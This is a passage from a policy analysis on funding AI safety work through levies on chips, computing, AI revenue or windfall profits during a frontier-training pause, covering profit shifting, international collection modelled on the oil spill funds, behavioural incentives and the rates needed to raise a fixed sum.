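**Shifting profits.** A group of companies can lower its levy by moving profit to an affiliate that doesn't owe the levy. Suppose the developer with a profit of $10.4 billion pays a foreign affiliate $5 billion a year for the right to use its own model. Its levy falls from $640 million to $140 million. Tax officials normally compare such a payment with what an unrelated company would have paid, but no one sells the rights to a frontier model on an open market. Oil does have a market price, so Britain's draft oil levy can substitute that price when a company sells to an affiliate. The global minimum tax makes shifting profit abroad somewhat less useful, but it would not apply the windfall rate to the profit that moved.

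Profit can also move between companies in the same country. A chip maker that owned the loss-making developer could sell it chips at a $5 billion discount. The chip maker would save $500 million in levy, while the developer would make a profit of $3.6 billion, still below its normal return of $4 billion. Taxing the two as one company would make the discount pointless, but it would let the developer's losses and unused normal return reduce the chip maker's bill by about $540 million. It is better to tax them separately and value the chips at the price other customers pay.

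Mergers create a similar loophole. The OBR reports that North Sea companies with large past losses have merged with profitable ones, which reduced its forecast of oil and gas receipts for the next few years. An AI levy that let companies deduct past losses would give profitable chip makers and hyperscalers a reason to buy struggling developers.

**Splitting businesses.** A levy on AI profits alone requires dividing a company's shared costs between AI and its other products. If a hyperscaler had $30 billion of shared costs, assigning 60 per cent of them to AI instead of 40 would cut its AI profit by $6 billion and its levy by $600 million, without any change to the business. Sanders's bill would separate AI companies from other businesses and rule out shared directors, joint ventures and loans between them. Axios doubts that a large technology company could clearly separate its AI business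 from the rest.

Britain ring-fences North Sea profits so that companies can't reduce them with losses from other activities. That works because an oil field is easy to identify. It is much harder to separate the AI profits of a data centre that runs both search and a chatbot. A government could avoid this problem by taxing all the profits of any very large company that trains, hosts or supplies AI, much as Superfund's corporate income tax covered companies that had never handled a hazardous substance. The levy would then fall partly on profits from advertising and office software, but its rate could be lower.

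**Raising costs.** A company can also shrink its profit by spending more, but this rarely pays when the levy is low. With a 10 per cent levy and a 21 per cent corporate tax, an extra $1 billion of bonuses would save at most $310 million in tax and cost the shareholders at least $690 million. At Britain's 78 per cent rate for oil companies, £1 billion of unnecessary spending would cost them only £220 million. A very high windfall rate would therefore need much closer checks on costs.

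Accounting losses are more tempting because they use up no cash. During a pause, a developer could announce that its idle chips had lost $6.4 billion in value and cancel its entire windfall profit for the year. The claim might be true, which would make it hard to challenge. The law could require every company to spread the cost of its chips over a fixed number of years, so that a sudden write-down would not change the levy.

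## Collecting a levy across borders

Suppose an American company designs a chip, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and an operator installs it in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). An American AI developer rents the chip and uses it to answer questions from a business in Germany. Each of the four governments could claim a levy on part of that chain. Unless they coordinate, the same activity could be taxed two or three times, or not at all.

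### One chip, four governments

| Levy base | Who could collect | How two levies could apply | How none could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | United States (designer), Taiwan (foundry), UAE (import or first use) | The United States taxes the sale and the UAE taxes the installation | The United States taxes only imports, Taiwan exempts exports and the UAE has no levy |
| Chip-hours | UAE; the United States, if it taxes American operators' foreign sites | Both tax the same site | The UAE has no levy and the operator isn't American |
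| Product revenue | Germany (customer), United States (seller) | The United States taxes all its companies' sales and Germany taxes all its residents' purchases | The United States taxes only domestic sales and Germany has no levy |
| Windfall profit | Any country where one of the companies reports profit | Two countries claim the same profit | The companies report it in a country with no levy |

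If the United States charged the designer $1,000 for selling a $30,000 chip and the UAE charged the operator $1,000 for installing it, the chip would be taxed twice, for a total of $2,000. The usual remedy is a credit, which would let the operator subtract the American levy from the Emirati one. The UAE would then collect nothing unless its rate was higher. It would prefer a rule that gave its own levy priority, so to agree on a credit, the two countries would also have to agree on who gets the money.

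Value-added tax (VAT), which about 170 countries charge according to Bloomberg Tax, already has a rule for cross-border AI sales. Exporters generally owe no VAT on what they sell abroad, and the customer's country taxes the purchase instead. If every country taxed only its own residents' purchases of AI, the German business would pay one levy, to Germany, without any new treaty. The United States has no VAT, so Congress would have to write an export exemption into its levy.

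### How many countries have to agree

A chip levy needs the fewest countries to take part. The United States could tax most advanced chips by itself through Nvidia and AMD, and Taiwan and South Korea could tax other designers' chips through their own foundries. The chip in the example goes from Taiwan to the UAE without passing through an American port, so the US constitutional ban on taxing exports might not apply to it.

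A computing levy needs many more, because a company can build its next data centre in any country with enough electricity and permission to import the chips. A 3 per cent tax on the one-gigawatt data centre described earlier would cost its operator about $293 million a year. Building abroad would avoid the tax, but the saving would disappear if electricity there cost 3.3 cents more per kilowatt-hour. Taxes at this level would probably affect where companies build new data centres more than whether they move existing ones.

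Germany could introduce a revenue levy on its own, because its businesses are unlikely to leave the country to buy cheaper AI. Irwin and colleagues favour taxing AI where people use it, partly because the money would reach countries with few chips of their own, which they call the "Compute South". Under a levy on chip sales, these countries would pay higher prices while chip-producing countries kept the revenue.

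Profits are the hardest for one country to tax alone, because a developer can transfer the rights to its model to an affiliate in a low-tax country without moving any chips. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by moving intangible assets this way.

### The international oil spill funds

The closest working model for a shared levy is the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which compensate people and governments for oil tanker spills in member countries. Any company in a member country that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute, according to the Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The company pays the Funds directly, so the money never enters a national budget. Governments only have to report which companies received oil and how much.

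Each year, the members' assembly estimates the next year's costs and decides how much to collect. Companies pay into the general fund, which covers administration and smaller claims, in proportion to the oil they received in the previous calendar year (IOPC Funds, 2025). In November 2025 the assembly set the general fund's total at £8 million. Members had received about 1.43 billion tonnes in 2024, so the charge was roughly 0.56 pence a tonne. A refinery that received ten million tonnes would owe about £56,000.

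The assembly also called for £26.5 million for three spills, which brought the year's total to £34.5 million. That is about $45 million at $1.30 to the pound, less than a twentieth of the lower target for AI safety work. The Funds have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978.

The main fund has 123 member countries. The United States is only an observer and has its own oil spill tax and fund. China has joined only on behalf of Hong Kong. The system works without them because companies in member countries pay for spills in member countries, so non-members neither contribute nor benefit.

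Many governments fail to complete their oil reports. IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026) lists 30 members with reports missing at the end of 2025, including the Dominican Republic, which has not completed one since 1999. But most of these countries receive little oil. According to IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025), 95 of 124 reporting entities had filed for the previous year by October 2025, covering an estimated 97 per cent of the expected oil. Companies pay even more reliably, with unpaid contributions in September 2023 at 0.25 per cent of everything the fund had ever charged, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2024).

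The Funds have two ways to press governments that fall behind. If a country's reports or its companies' payments are two or more years late, the Funds still assess its government's claims after a spill and pay private victims, but they withhold the government's money until the country catches up. Sixteen members faced this penalty at the end of 2025, including Russia, which had two open cases from spills in 2024. Since 2023 the director has also been able to estimate a country's oil and send bills based on the estimate, so a government can't protect its companies by failing to report.

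Neither method helps when a company wants to pay but can't. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that sanctions have blocked Iranian contributions, and that the Funds have waived interest since 2023 and still cover spills. An AI fund that included both the United States and China could easily have the same problem.

A smaller Supplementary Fund offers 34 of the members extra cover. It treats every member as having received at least one million tonnes of oil, including landlocked Hungary and Slovakia. An AI fund could use a similar minimum so that countries with few chips still contribute.

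The oil model's main weakness for AI is that safety research is much harder to withhold than compensation. If researchers publish a way to make AI models safer, countries that didn't pay for the work can use it too. A country therefore has more to gain from staying out of a safety fund than from staying out of the oil funds. Even the oil funds may have to change. India receives the largest share of the oil, 17 per cent, and the agenda for the funds' November 2025 meeting includes an Indian submission on a conference to revise the treaty (IOPC Funds, 2025).

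### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

A digital services tax takes a percentage of what large online companies earn from users in a country, wherever the companies are based. Since 2019, France has charged 3 per cent on certain digital revenue of companies with more than €750 million of revenue worldwide and €25 million in France (Jacobs, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*). French lawmakers have proposed doubling the rate.

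On 21 November 2026, the European Council's president, António Costa, proposed a 3 per cent EU-wide tax on online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would help finance the EU's next seven-year budget, which would be about a quarter larger than the current one, according to The Irish Times' *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal in bid to reach agreement* (2026). AI subscriptions and model access are not among the taxed activities, so a safety levy on them would need its own rules.

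Every EU country has to agree to the tax. Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Malta are reluctant, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026) reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said after a summit on 26 November that the tax had "broad support". The same idea failed in 2018, and a version limited to advertising failed in 2019. The next budget talks are on 17 and 18 December, according to Townhall's *Brussels’ Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), a column opposing the tax.

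The United States says these taxes discriminate against American companies, because the high thresholds exempt most of their smaller rivals. In June 2026, Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on exports from any country that imposed such a tax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. He said the tariff would override existing trade agreements, including the deal that caps American tariffs on European goods at 15 per cent.

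He would struggle to do that immediately. The Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February 2026. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains that the trade law he now uses instead, Section 301, requires an investigation, public comment and a hearing. But officials have a head start, since they concluded in 2021 that the Austrian, Spanish and British taxes were discriminatory.

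Threats have not ended the existing taxes. Townhall estimates that American companies pay $2.96 billion a year in digital services taxes, almost three times the lower target for AI safety work. According to Mondaq's *If Countries Dish Out More DSTs, Section 899 Could Be Back*, the United States has obtained written promises from Argentina, Switzerland and four other countries not to impose such taxes. None of the six had such a tax, so they gave up little by promising.

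Customers may bear much of the cost. After Britain introduced a 2 per cent digital services tax in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers and Google added a 2 per cent surcharge to advertising shown in Britain. A German levy on AI would probably raise prices for German businesses too, and the American government would probably treat it as another digital services tax. Low thresholds would weaken any American claim that the levy was discriminatory, because European and Chinese sellers would also pay. The claim would be weaker still if the United States had joined the pause and taxed AI sales at home.

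### The minimum tax that exempts American groups

The global minimum tax is meant to discourage profit shifting. Large multinationals are supposed to pay at least 15 per cent in every country where they report profits. If an affiliate earns $5 billion in a country that charges 5 per cent, it pays $250 million there and still owes $500 million. The low-tax country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

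The United States objected to other governments collecting this top-up from American groups. In 2025 Congress considered Section 899, a "revenge tax" aimed at countries whose taxes it saw as unfair. According to Mondaq, the Treasury dropped the idea in June of that year after reaching an understanding that American companies would be exempt from key parts of the minimum tax.

In January 2026, the more than 140 countries that negotiate tax rules through the OECD formalised the exemption. If the affiliate in the example belongs to an American group, Germany can't collect the missing $500 million. The country where the affiliate reports its profit can still collect it, and the United States applies its own tax to American companies' foreign income.

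This compromise preserved the minimum tax because many multinationals aren't American. The same exemption in an AI windfall levy would exclude Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would otherwise pay most of it.

### The stalled shipping charge

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has tried to create the first global carbon price for an entire industry. Ships would pay for emissions above a set limit, and the money would reward cleaner vessels and help countries vulnerable to climate change (The Straits Times, *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*). The rules would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85 per cent of shipping's emissions (PortNews, *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027*, 2026).

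Governments approved the plan in principle in April 2025, voting 63 to 16. *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the Trump administration then threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported it, especially developing ones. In October, governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to drop the plan, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The next talks ended on 4 December 2026 without a deal. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that no charge can now begin before 2029.

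The plan's supporters may have had enough votes to adopt it. Adoption takes two-thirds of the countries voting, according to PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) cites observers of the September talks who thought at least two-thirds of countries supported central pricing and collection. But countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The opponents in 2025 included Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registers, and the UAE, which hosts the data centre in the example.

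Control of the money was a particular source of disagreement. The proposed fund still faced strong opposition in September, after negotiators had changed its terms and name, and a maritime source told AFP that the industry doubted the IMO could manage global financial flows. But shipping companies also dislike rules that differ between countries. Nine industry organisations warned in November that separate national and regional systems could charge shipowners several times for the same emissions. AI companies might support a common levy for the same reason, if the alternative were a different levy in every country.

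### When only some countries pause

If the United States, Europe and Taiwan paused frontier training but the UAE did not, the pause would give developers that wanted to keep training a much stronger reason to move there than a levy of a few per cent would. A research pause might idle 15 to 33 per cent of the world's chip-hours. If developers moved all of that work to the UAE instead, the world total would not fall, but the pausing countries would collect no levy on those hours. The UAE would first need enough data centres, which would take years to build.

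A German levy on AI purchases would still apply if the model ran in the UAE. A levy on profits might raise less, because a developer could move its profits there along with the training. An American chip levy would collect $1,000 on every chip sold to the UAE, but the pausing governments would have good reason to ban those sales. If three million of the ten million chips sold each year went to countries outside the pause, a ban would cut the levy's annual revenue from $10 billion to $7 billion.

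On 20 November 2026, Trump said American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres abroad. He gave no details and had not yet told his officials, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He presented the tax as a reason for Americans to welcome data centres at home, not as a safety measure.

Such a tax could protect an American computing levy by making relocation more expensive. It would need an act of Congress, because a tariff applies to imported goods and the output of a data centre in the UAE doesn't pass through customs. The president could more easily charge a fee for chip export licences, but that would raise the same constitutional doubts as the 15 per cent China arrangement. A tax on building also wouldn't apply to a company that rented a data centre from an Emirati owner. If the UAE had its own computing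 levy, an American company that built there would pay both governments.

### National levies with a common minimum

Countries could agree on a minimum rate, collect the levy themselves and keep the money for their own safety agencies. This would work much like the global minimum tax. If the minimum were 3 per cent of data-centre receipts, the one-gigawatt site would owe $293 million. If the UAE charged only 1 per cent, it would collect $98 million and the United States would collect the other $195 million from the site's American operator. The operator would save nothing by moving there, and the UAE would give up revenue for no benefit.

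The UAE could still undercut the minimum by charging the full 3 per cent and returning $195 million through cheaper electricity, a discount of about 2.2 cents a kilowatt-hour. It could also let an Emirati company own the site, and if the UAE had not signed the agreement, no member could collect the shortfall as the operator's home country. Members could respond by taxing their own residents' purchases from that operator, since a German customer can't move as easily as a company can change who owns a building.

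A country could also collect the levy properly but spend the money on something other than safety work. The agreement would therefore need to set a minimum level of safety spending as well as a minimum rate.

If the United States left, this arrangement would lose the government best placed to collect the top-up from American operators. The other members could keep their own levies, as European countries have kept their digital services taxes, but they would probably face the same threats of retaliation.

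### Collection by chip-producing states

The United States could instead tax its chip designers' worldwide sales, while Taiwan and South Korea taxed the chips their foundries made for other designers. Three governments could set this up faster than a hundred could, and they would already have collected the levy on most smuggled chips.

Taiwan and South Korea could do little damage to the levy by leaving, because the United States would still collect from Nvidia and AMD, and a chip designer can't quickly move its most advanced chips to another foundry. An American withdrawal would end the levy. Taiwan could try to tax the same chips at the foundry, but it is unlikely to tax American companies against Washington's wishes while it depends on the United States for its security.

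China would probably stay out and could make more of its own chips. Importing countries might also object to paying for a fund they didn't control. They could respond with their own import levies, which would tax the same chips twice. The producing countries could reduce that risk by sharing the money according to where companies installed the chips, which a chip registry would show.

### A treaty fund

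A treaty fund would work like the oil funds. Companies in member countries with more than a set number of chips would pay the fund directly, and an assembly would decide each year how much the fund needed. Raising $10 billion would take $500 per H100-equivalent, the same as with an annual fee on installed chips. Sending estimated bills, as the oil funds now can, would discourage governments from hiding chips.

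When a fixed sum is divided among members and a large one leaves, the others have to pay its share. If India left the oil funds, the other members' bills would rise by about a fifth. Five American-owned developers have between 30 and 50 per cent of the world's AI computing. If all their chips were in the United States and it left the levy, the loss of those chips alone would raise everyone else's bills by between 43 and 100 per cent. That might lead other countries to leave too.

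The fund would also need something to withhold from members that didn't pay. Chips are the obvious choice, since the producing countries could refuse to license exports to those members. That penalty would work against the UAE or Germany but hardly against the United States, which would be one of the countries enforcing it.

The best protection against an American withdrawal may be to put the levy in the same treaty as the pause. A pause would need American participation anyway, because so many of the leading developers are American. If the treaty released the other members from the pause when a country stopped paying, the United States could not stop funding safety work and still expect China to keep its training halted. However, a dispute over money could then end the pause.

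## How each levy changes behaviour

A levy gives people a reason to do less of whatever it taxes. Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center point out that this creates a conflict for AI taxes, which often aim both to slow AI down and to raise money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much. A training pause makes the choice easier because the law already stops the most dangerous activity. The levy then only has to raise money, so it should fall on something people will keep doing when it costs more.

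### Revenue or deterrence

The size of the conflict depends on elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose companies would buy ten million chips a year at $30,000 each, and sellers pass the whole levy on to them. The table compares elasticities of 0.2 and 2, measured at the original price, assuming purchases fall in a straight line as the levy rises.

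| Levy per chip | Fall in sales (elasticity 0.2) | Revenue (elasticity 0.2) | Fall in sales (elasticity 2) | Revenue (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.7% | $9.9 billion | 7% | $9.3 billion |
| $3,000 | 2% | $29.4 billion | 20% | $24.0 billion |
| $7,500 | 5% | $71.3 billion | 50% | $37.5 billion |
| $12,000 | 8% | $110.4 billion | 80% | $24.0 billion |

Even the $12,000 levy mainly raises money if buyers hardly respond to price, but if they respond strongly, it eliminates most sales and raises no more than a $3,000 levy would. A levy of $1,000 a chip, which roughly meets the higher target, raises similar revenue in both cases.

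A pause would probably make chip buyers more sensitive to price. A developer short of computing power will pay extra for almost any chip, but one whose chips fell idle when the pause began can put off buying more.

Customers can also keep spending the same amount and get less for it. Brett Hollenbeck and Kosuke Uetake studied every legal cannabis sale in Washington state over three years, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They found that when prices rose, customers switched to cheaper products and total sales held steady. If AI customers responded to a levy by switching to smaller models, a percentage levy on revenue could still raise about as much. A levy on chip-hours would raise less, because smaller models need less computing.

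### The case against taxing inputs

Economists also object more generally to levies on chips and computing because they tax inputs, the things firms use to make other things. Suppose a company can process its invoices with $100 of AI computing or $105 of clerical work, so it chooses computing. A 10 per cent levy raises the cost of computing to $110, and the company switches to clerks. The same job now uses $5 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government had taxed the company's final product instead, the company would have kept the cheaper method and the tax would have raised money.

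Diamond and Mirrlees generalised this idea in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). They showed that a government with a full set of well-chosen taxes on consumers should leave sales between firms untaxed. If firms make no pure profit, a tax on an input must raise the prices of final goods. The government could raise the same money by taxing those goods directly, without raising their prices any further or pushing firms towards costlier methods. According to *Optimal Inefficient Production*, the same theorem underlies the case for free trade and for taxing all industries equally.

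AI markets don't fit the theorem's assumptions very well. It assumes that private firms earn no pure profit, or that the government takes all of it, but Nvidia's profit is far above a normal return. It assumes that the government can tax every consumer good at any rate it likes, but the United States has no VAT. It also assumes that production does no harm to people outside the market, but the risk of such harm is the reason for a training pause.

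Even within the theory, a country that cares only about its own citizens has a reason to tax some trade. Diamond and Mirrlees write of such a country, "If there is a monopoly position to be exploited, it should be." American companies design most advanced chips, so foreign buyers might bear part of an American chip levy. But Diamond and Mirrlees don't recommend ignoring foreigners' welfare, and a government that wants other countries to join a pause has good reason to consider it.

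### Inputs that put other people at risk

Taxing an input can make an economy more efficient if using it harms other people. Suppose each chip-hour causes 1 cent of expected harm to people who neither buy nor sell it. A levy of 1 cent per chip-hour would lead companies to give up only the chip-hours worth less than their full cost, including that harm.

This supports having a levy but doesn't say how high it should be. Faivre and Cen note that catastrophic risk is hard to price because it involves a low probability of enormous damage. The harm also doesn't rise steadily with the amount of computing. A training run that produces a more dangerous model than any before it adds far more risk than a later run that merely matches it. A weather forecast adds almost none. A uniform levy would charge the same for an hour of computing in all three cases. Because so few companies can train at the frontier,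 forbidding dangerous runs is more practical than finding the right price for them.

During a pause, the remaining risks include misuse of existing models and a growing stock of chips that someone could divert to secret training. Faivre and Cen favour taxing close to production when harm arises there and is hard to reverse. This approach suits the risk from chips better than the risk from misuse, which depends on what customers do. Chips also need inspecting, and if that costs the public $50 per chip each year, charging the owner $50 only recovers the cost.

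There are other exceptions to the rule against taxing inputs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should start taxing AI once office workers and others in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work. Their argument concerns workers' incentives, so it can't help set the rate of a safety levy.

### Korinek and Lockwood's advice

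*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) applies the theory to two stages of a possible future. In the first, machines replace much human labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments should then tax the AI services that people buy for their own use and exempt those that businesses buy. A token tax could work this way, whereas a tax on computing equipment would discourage investment.

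In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources for their own purposes. A consumption tax would not cover that share, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital, including their computing equipment. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 per cent a year.

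Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave out taxes meant to change behaviour, including those that respond to existential risk. Their objection to taxing computing equipment in the first stage therefore applies to taxes for general revenue, and doesn't settle whether a safety levy is worthwhile.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice on profit applies more directly. A company earns a rent when its return exceeds what it needed to justify the investment, so taxing only the excess doesn't deter the investment. They add that if the producers of computing equipment earn large rents, taxing those rents is an efficient way to raise money.

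In the chip example, at an elasticity of 2, the $1,000 levy prevents the sale of about 667,000 chips. If each chip costs $7,500 to make, the manufacturer loses $22,500 of profit on each lost sale, or $15 billion, while the levy raises only $9.3 billion. At an elasticity of 0.2, the manufacturer loses $1.5 billion. In practice, it would probably absorb part of the levy to keep some of those sales. As long as factories can't keep up with orders, it could absorb the whole levy and still sell every chip, but a research pause might end that shortage. A levy on the manufacturer's rents wouldn't reduce sales, with or without a shortage.

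### The critics of a compute tax

Supporters and critics largely agree that a tax on computing would slow AI down. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson likes the idea for that reason. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that computing isn't a vice like smoking and quotes Korinek and Lockwood's comparison with "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". But how much a tax would slow AI depends on the rate. The chip-hour levy in the earlier example would take 0.4 per cent of a data-centre operator's income at the lower target, which would probably slow AI very little, and 4 per cent at the higher one.

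ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from a technology policy think tank, raises four objections:

- **Productivity.** Higher costs would slow the adoption of AI, especially by small firms.
- **Relocation.** Investment would move to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the UAE.
- **The tax base.** Labour's share of income, now about 57 per cent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, so the government doesn't need a replacement.
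- **Unemployment.** At most about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation, so mass unemployment is unlikely.

The last two don't apply to a safety levy, which isn't meant to replace income tax or support people who lose their jobs. Relocation is a real risk if only some countries join a pause, though the pause itself would be the main cause. The productivity objection applies to any levy that raises the price of AI, and it gets stronger as the rate rises.

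In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that data centres are capital, and that taxing mobile capital mostly hurts workers because investment falls and wages fall with it. But American tax law already favours this kind of capital. Korinek and Lockwood point out that when a company can write off equipment early and also deduct the interest on the loan that paid for it, the effective tax rate can be negative. A small levy on a debt-financed data centre might therefore only reduce an existing subsidy.

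Albrecht also suggests that computing may deserve a subsidy, because companies learn from one another's models and other industries build on the results. But he doubts that anyone knows how to design such a subsidy. A research pause weakens the case for it, since one aim of a pause is to stop better training methods from spreading.

His argument about definitions is stronger. A narrow definition of taxable computing encourages companies to relabel their work, while a broad one covers everything with a processor. Enforcing a pause requires solving much of this problem anyway, because inspectors need to know which chips to watch, but every exemption would attract lobbyists.

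Economic Forces also quotes Korinek's view that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". Gordon and Patel likewise doubt that any AI tax could do much about the federal debt. Both compare the revenue with very large needs, such as a universal basic income or the national debt, but a safety fund could do a great deal with $10 billion a year.

Albrecht points out that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. If a pause halves the tax base and the government doubles the rate to compensate, the loss on each remaining unit of the base quadruples. With half as many units, the total loss doubles while revenue stays the same.

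### What each levy rewards during a pause

**Chips and chip-hours.** A developer that expects the pause to end may want to stockpile chips so it can start training immediately when it does. Suppose it buys 100,000 H100-equivalents for $3 billion and leaves them idle for five years. A sales levy of $1,000 per chip costs it $100 million upfront. A charge for hours available costs $50 million a year at the higher target, or $250 million over the five years. A charge for hours used costs nothing while the chips sit idle.

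A levy on the hours chips are available discourages stockpiling more than the other levies do, and it encourages owners to scrap chips they can't use. Exempting sealed chips would also encourage owners to ask inspectors to seal their chips, which would help the pause.

All of these levies reward companies for doing more with less computing. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats taxes on electricity or calculations as penalties for inefficiency. Such penalties are welcome when the aim is to save power, but during a pause they could help a secret programme manage with fewer chips, because some of the methods that make existing models cheaper to run also make new ones cheaper to train. The levies would add only slightly to this risk, since companies already save a lot of money by using less computing.

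**Product revenue.** A levy on sales gives companies a reason to make things themselves instead of buying them. Washington state once charged cannabis firms 25 per cent of their receipts at every stage of production, so a grower that processed its own crop avoided the tax on one sale. The state later replaced this with a tax on retail sales alone. Hansen, Miller and Weber (2021), in *Vertical Integration and Production Inefficiency*, estimate that production rose by 23 per cent after the change.

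They also found that when the share of a sale that the seller kept after tax fell by 1 per cent, vertical integration (combining stages of production within one firm) rose by 0.15 per cent in the short run and more than twice that in the long run. If AI companies responded in the same way, a 3 per cent levy would increase integration by about half a per cent at first and perhaps 1 per cent later. Faivre and Cen also think that few ordinary businesses would develop AI from scratch to avoid a low tax on model access.

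Even a small shift could matter to inspectors, because in-house use leaves no invoices. In a narrow pause, the levy would also give developers a slight reason to use their chips for experiments instead of serving customers. Taxing in-house use at its market value would remove both incentives.

**Profit.** A windfall levy changes use the least. If one plan earns a developer a windfall of $10 billion and another earns $8 billion, a 10 per cent levy leaves $9 billion from the first and $7.2 billion from the second, so the developer still chooses the first.

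This does not hold for risky investments if the government taxes gains but doesn't refund losses. A project with an even chance of gaining $12 billion or losing $10 billion is worth $1 billion on average. A 10 per cent levy on the gain reduces that to $400 million, and a 20 per cent levy turns it into an expected loss of $200 million. Korinek and Lockwood warn that high profits may partly be a reward for taking such risks. A government that had stopped frontier training might be willing to discourage some of this risk-taking.

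### Who would want the pause to end

If a levy stops when the pause does, every company that pays it would gain from an early end to the pause. For most of them, the pause matters much more than the levy. The chip maker in the earlier windfall example would lose $50 billion of profit a year if its sales fell by a third. At $30,000 a chip, it would still sell about 4.4 million chips a year, so a levy of $1,000 per chip would cost it at most $4.4 billion a year. It would therefore lobby against the pause even without the levy.

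Some companies would gain from a longer pause. In a capacity freeze, the owner of the 40,000-chip data centre could earn an extra $613 million a year from higher rents, while the chip-hour levy would cost it only $50 million at the higher target. A 50 per cent windfall levy would still leave the owner more than $300 million a year better off, so a windfall levy can reduce the incentive to prolong the pause but not remove it.

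| Levy base | Who might want an early end | Who might want a longer pause | What raises the safety fund's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers that lose orders | Companies that already own plenty of chips | More purchases of new chips |
| Chip-hours | Developers with idle chips | Data-centre owners charging higher rents | More chips in service, or busier ones |
| Product revenue | Developers losing customers to open-weight models | Developers protected from stronger rivals | More spending on AI |
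| Windfall profit | Chip makers with falling profits | Developers and data-centre owners with rising profits | Higher profits at companies that pay the levy |

The same developer's support for a pause could depend on what the pause covered. It would want a narrow pause to end before open-weight rivals caught up, but it might welcome a research pause that stopped those rivals too.

A levy that continued at the same rate after the pause would give companies no tax reason to end the pause early, though they would still have their other reasons.

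### The safety fund's own interest

The agency that receives the levy also has a stake in the industry. In the earlier example, companies with 100 chips in service buy 70 more in the first year of a research pause, or 110 in a narrow one. A levy of $1,000 a chip would raise 57 per cent more under the narrow pause. If the same agency advised the government on whether experiments were safe enough to resume, it would increase its own budget by saying yes.

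A fund financed by a levy on AI revenue would also gain from wider use of AI, including uses its own researchers considered dangerous. A windfall levy would give the fund an interest in high profits, even if they came from a lack of competition.

The agency could also have an interest in prolonging the pause. If its funding ended with the pause, its staff would lose their jobs once their research had made training safe enough to resume. Together, these incentives favour a long pause with lenient rules.

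The agency wouldn't necessarily act on them. Faivre and Cen cite two American cases in which tobacco money pays for work that may reduce smoking: company fees that help pay for tobacco regulation, and a California tobacco tax increase, approved in 2016, that helps pay for prevention lessons in schools. These cases show that an industry can finance work against its own sales, but not whether the regulators or schools have gone easier on tobacco to protect their income.

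A government could still reduce the temptation by giving decisions about the pause to officials funded by general taxation. Reserves and adjustable rates would also help, because they would make the agency's income depend less on the size of the industry.

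## Keeping revenue steady when the taxed activity shrinks

A government that needs a fixed sum every year has to raise a levy's rate when its base shrinks:

rate = target ÷ (base × share collected)

The share collected is the part of the base on which companies actually pay. Suppose the target is $10 billion and chip sales are $400 billion a year. If every seller pays, the rate is 2.5 per cent. If a fifth of sales escape the levy, the rate has to be 3.1 per cent. If total sales then halve, it has to rise to 6.25 per cent.

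### Rates at the end of 2026

The table assumes all the tax owed is collected. Sales and profits are the latest quarter's figures multiplied by four. A run rate is a company's own estimate of a year's revenue at its recent pace.

| Base | Size in a year | Rate for $1 billion | Rate for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | $430 billion | 0.23% | 2.3% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales after a two-thirds fall | $143 billion | 0.70% | 7.0% |
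| OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates | $131 billion | 0.76% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue | $107 billion | 0.93% | 9.3% |
| Electricity taxed under H.R. 10102 | 176 billion kWh | 0.57 cents per kWh | 5.7 cents per kWh |
| Nvidia's net profit | $261 billion | 0.38% | 3.8% |
| Nvidia's net profit after the same fall in sales | $92 billion | 1.1% | 10.9% |

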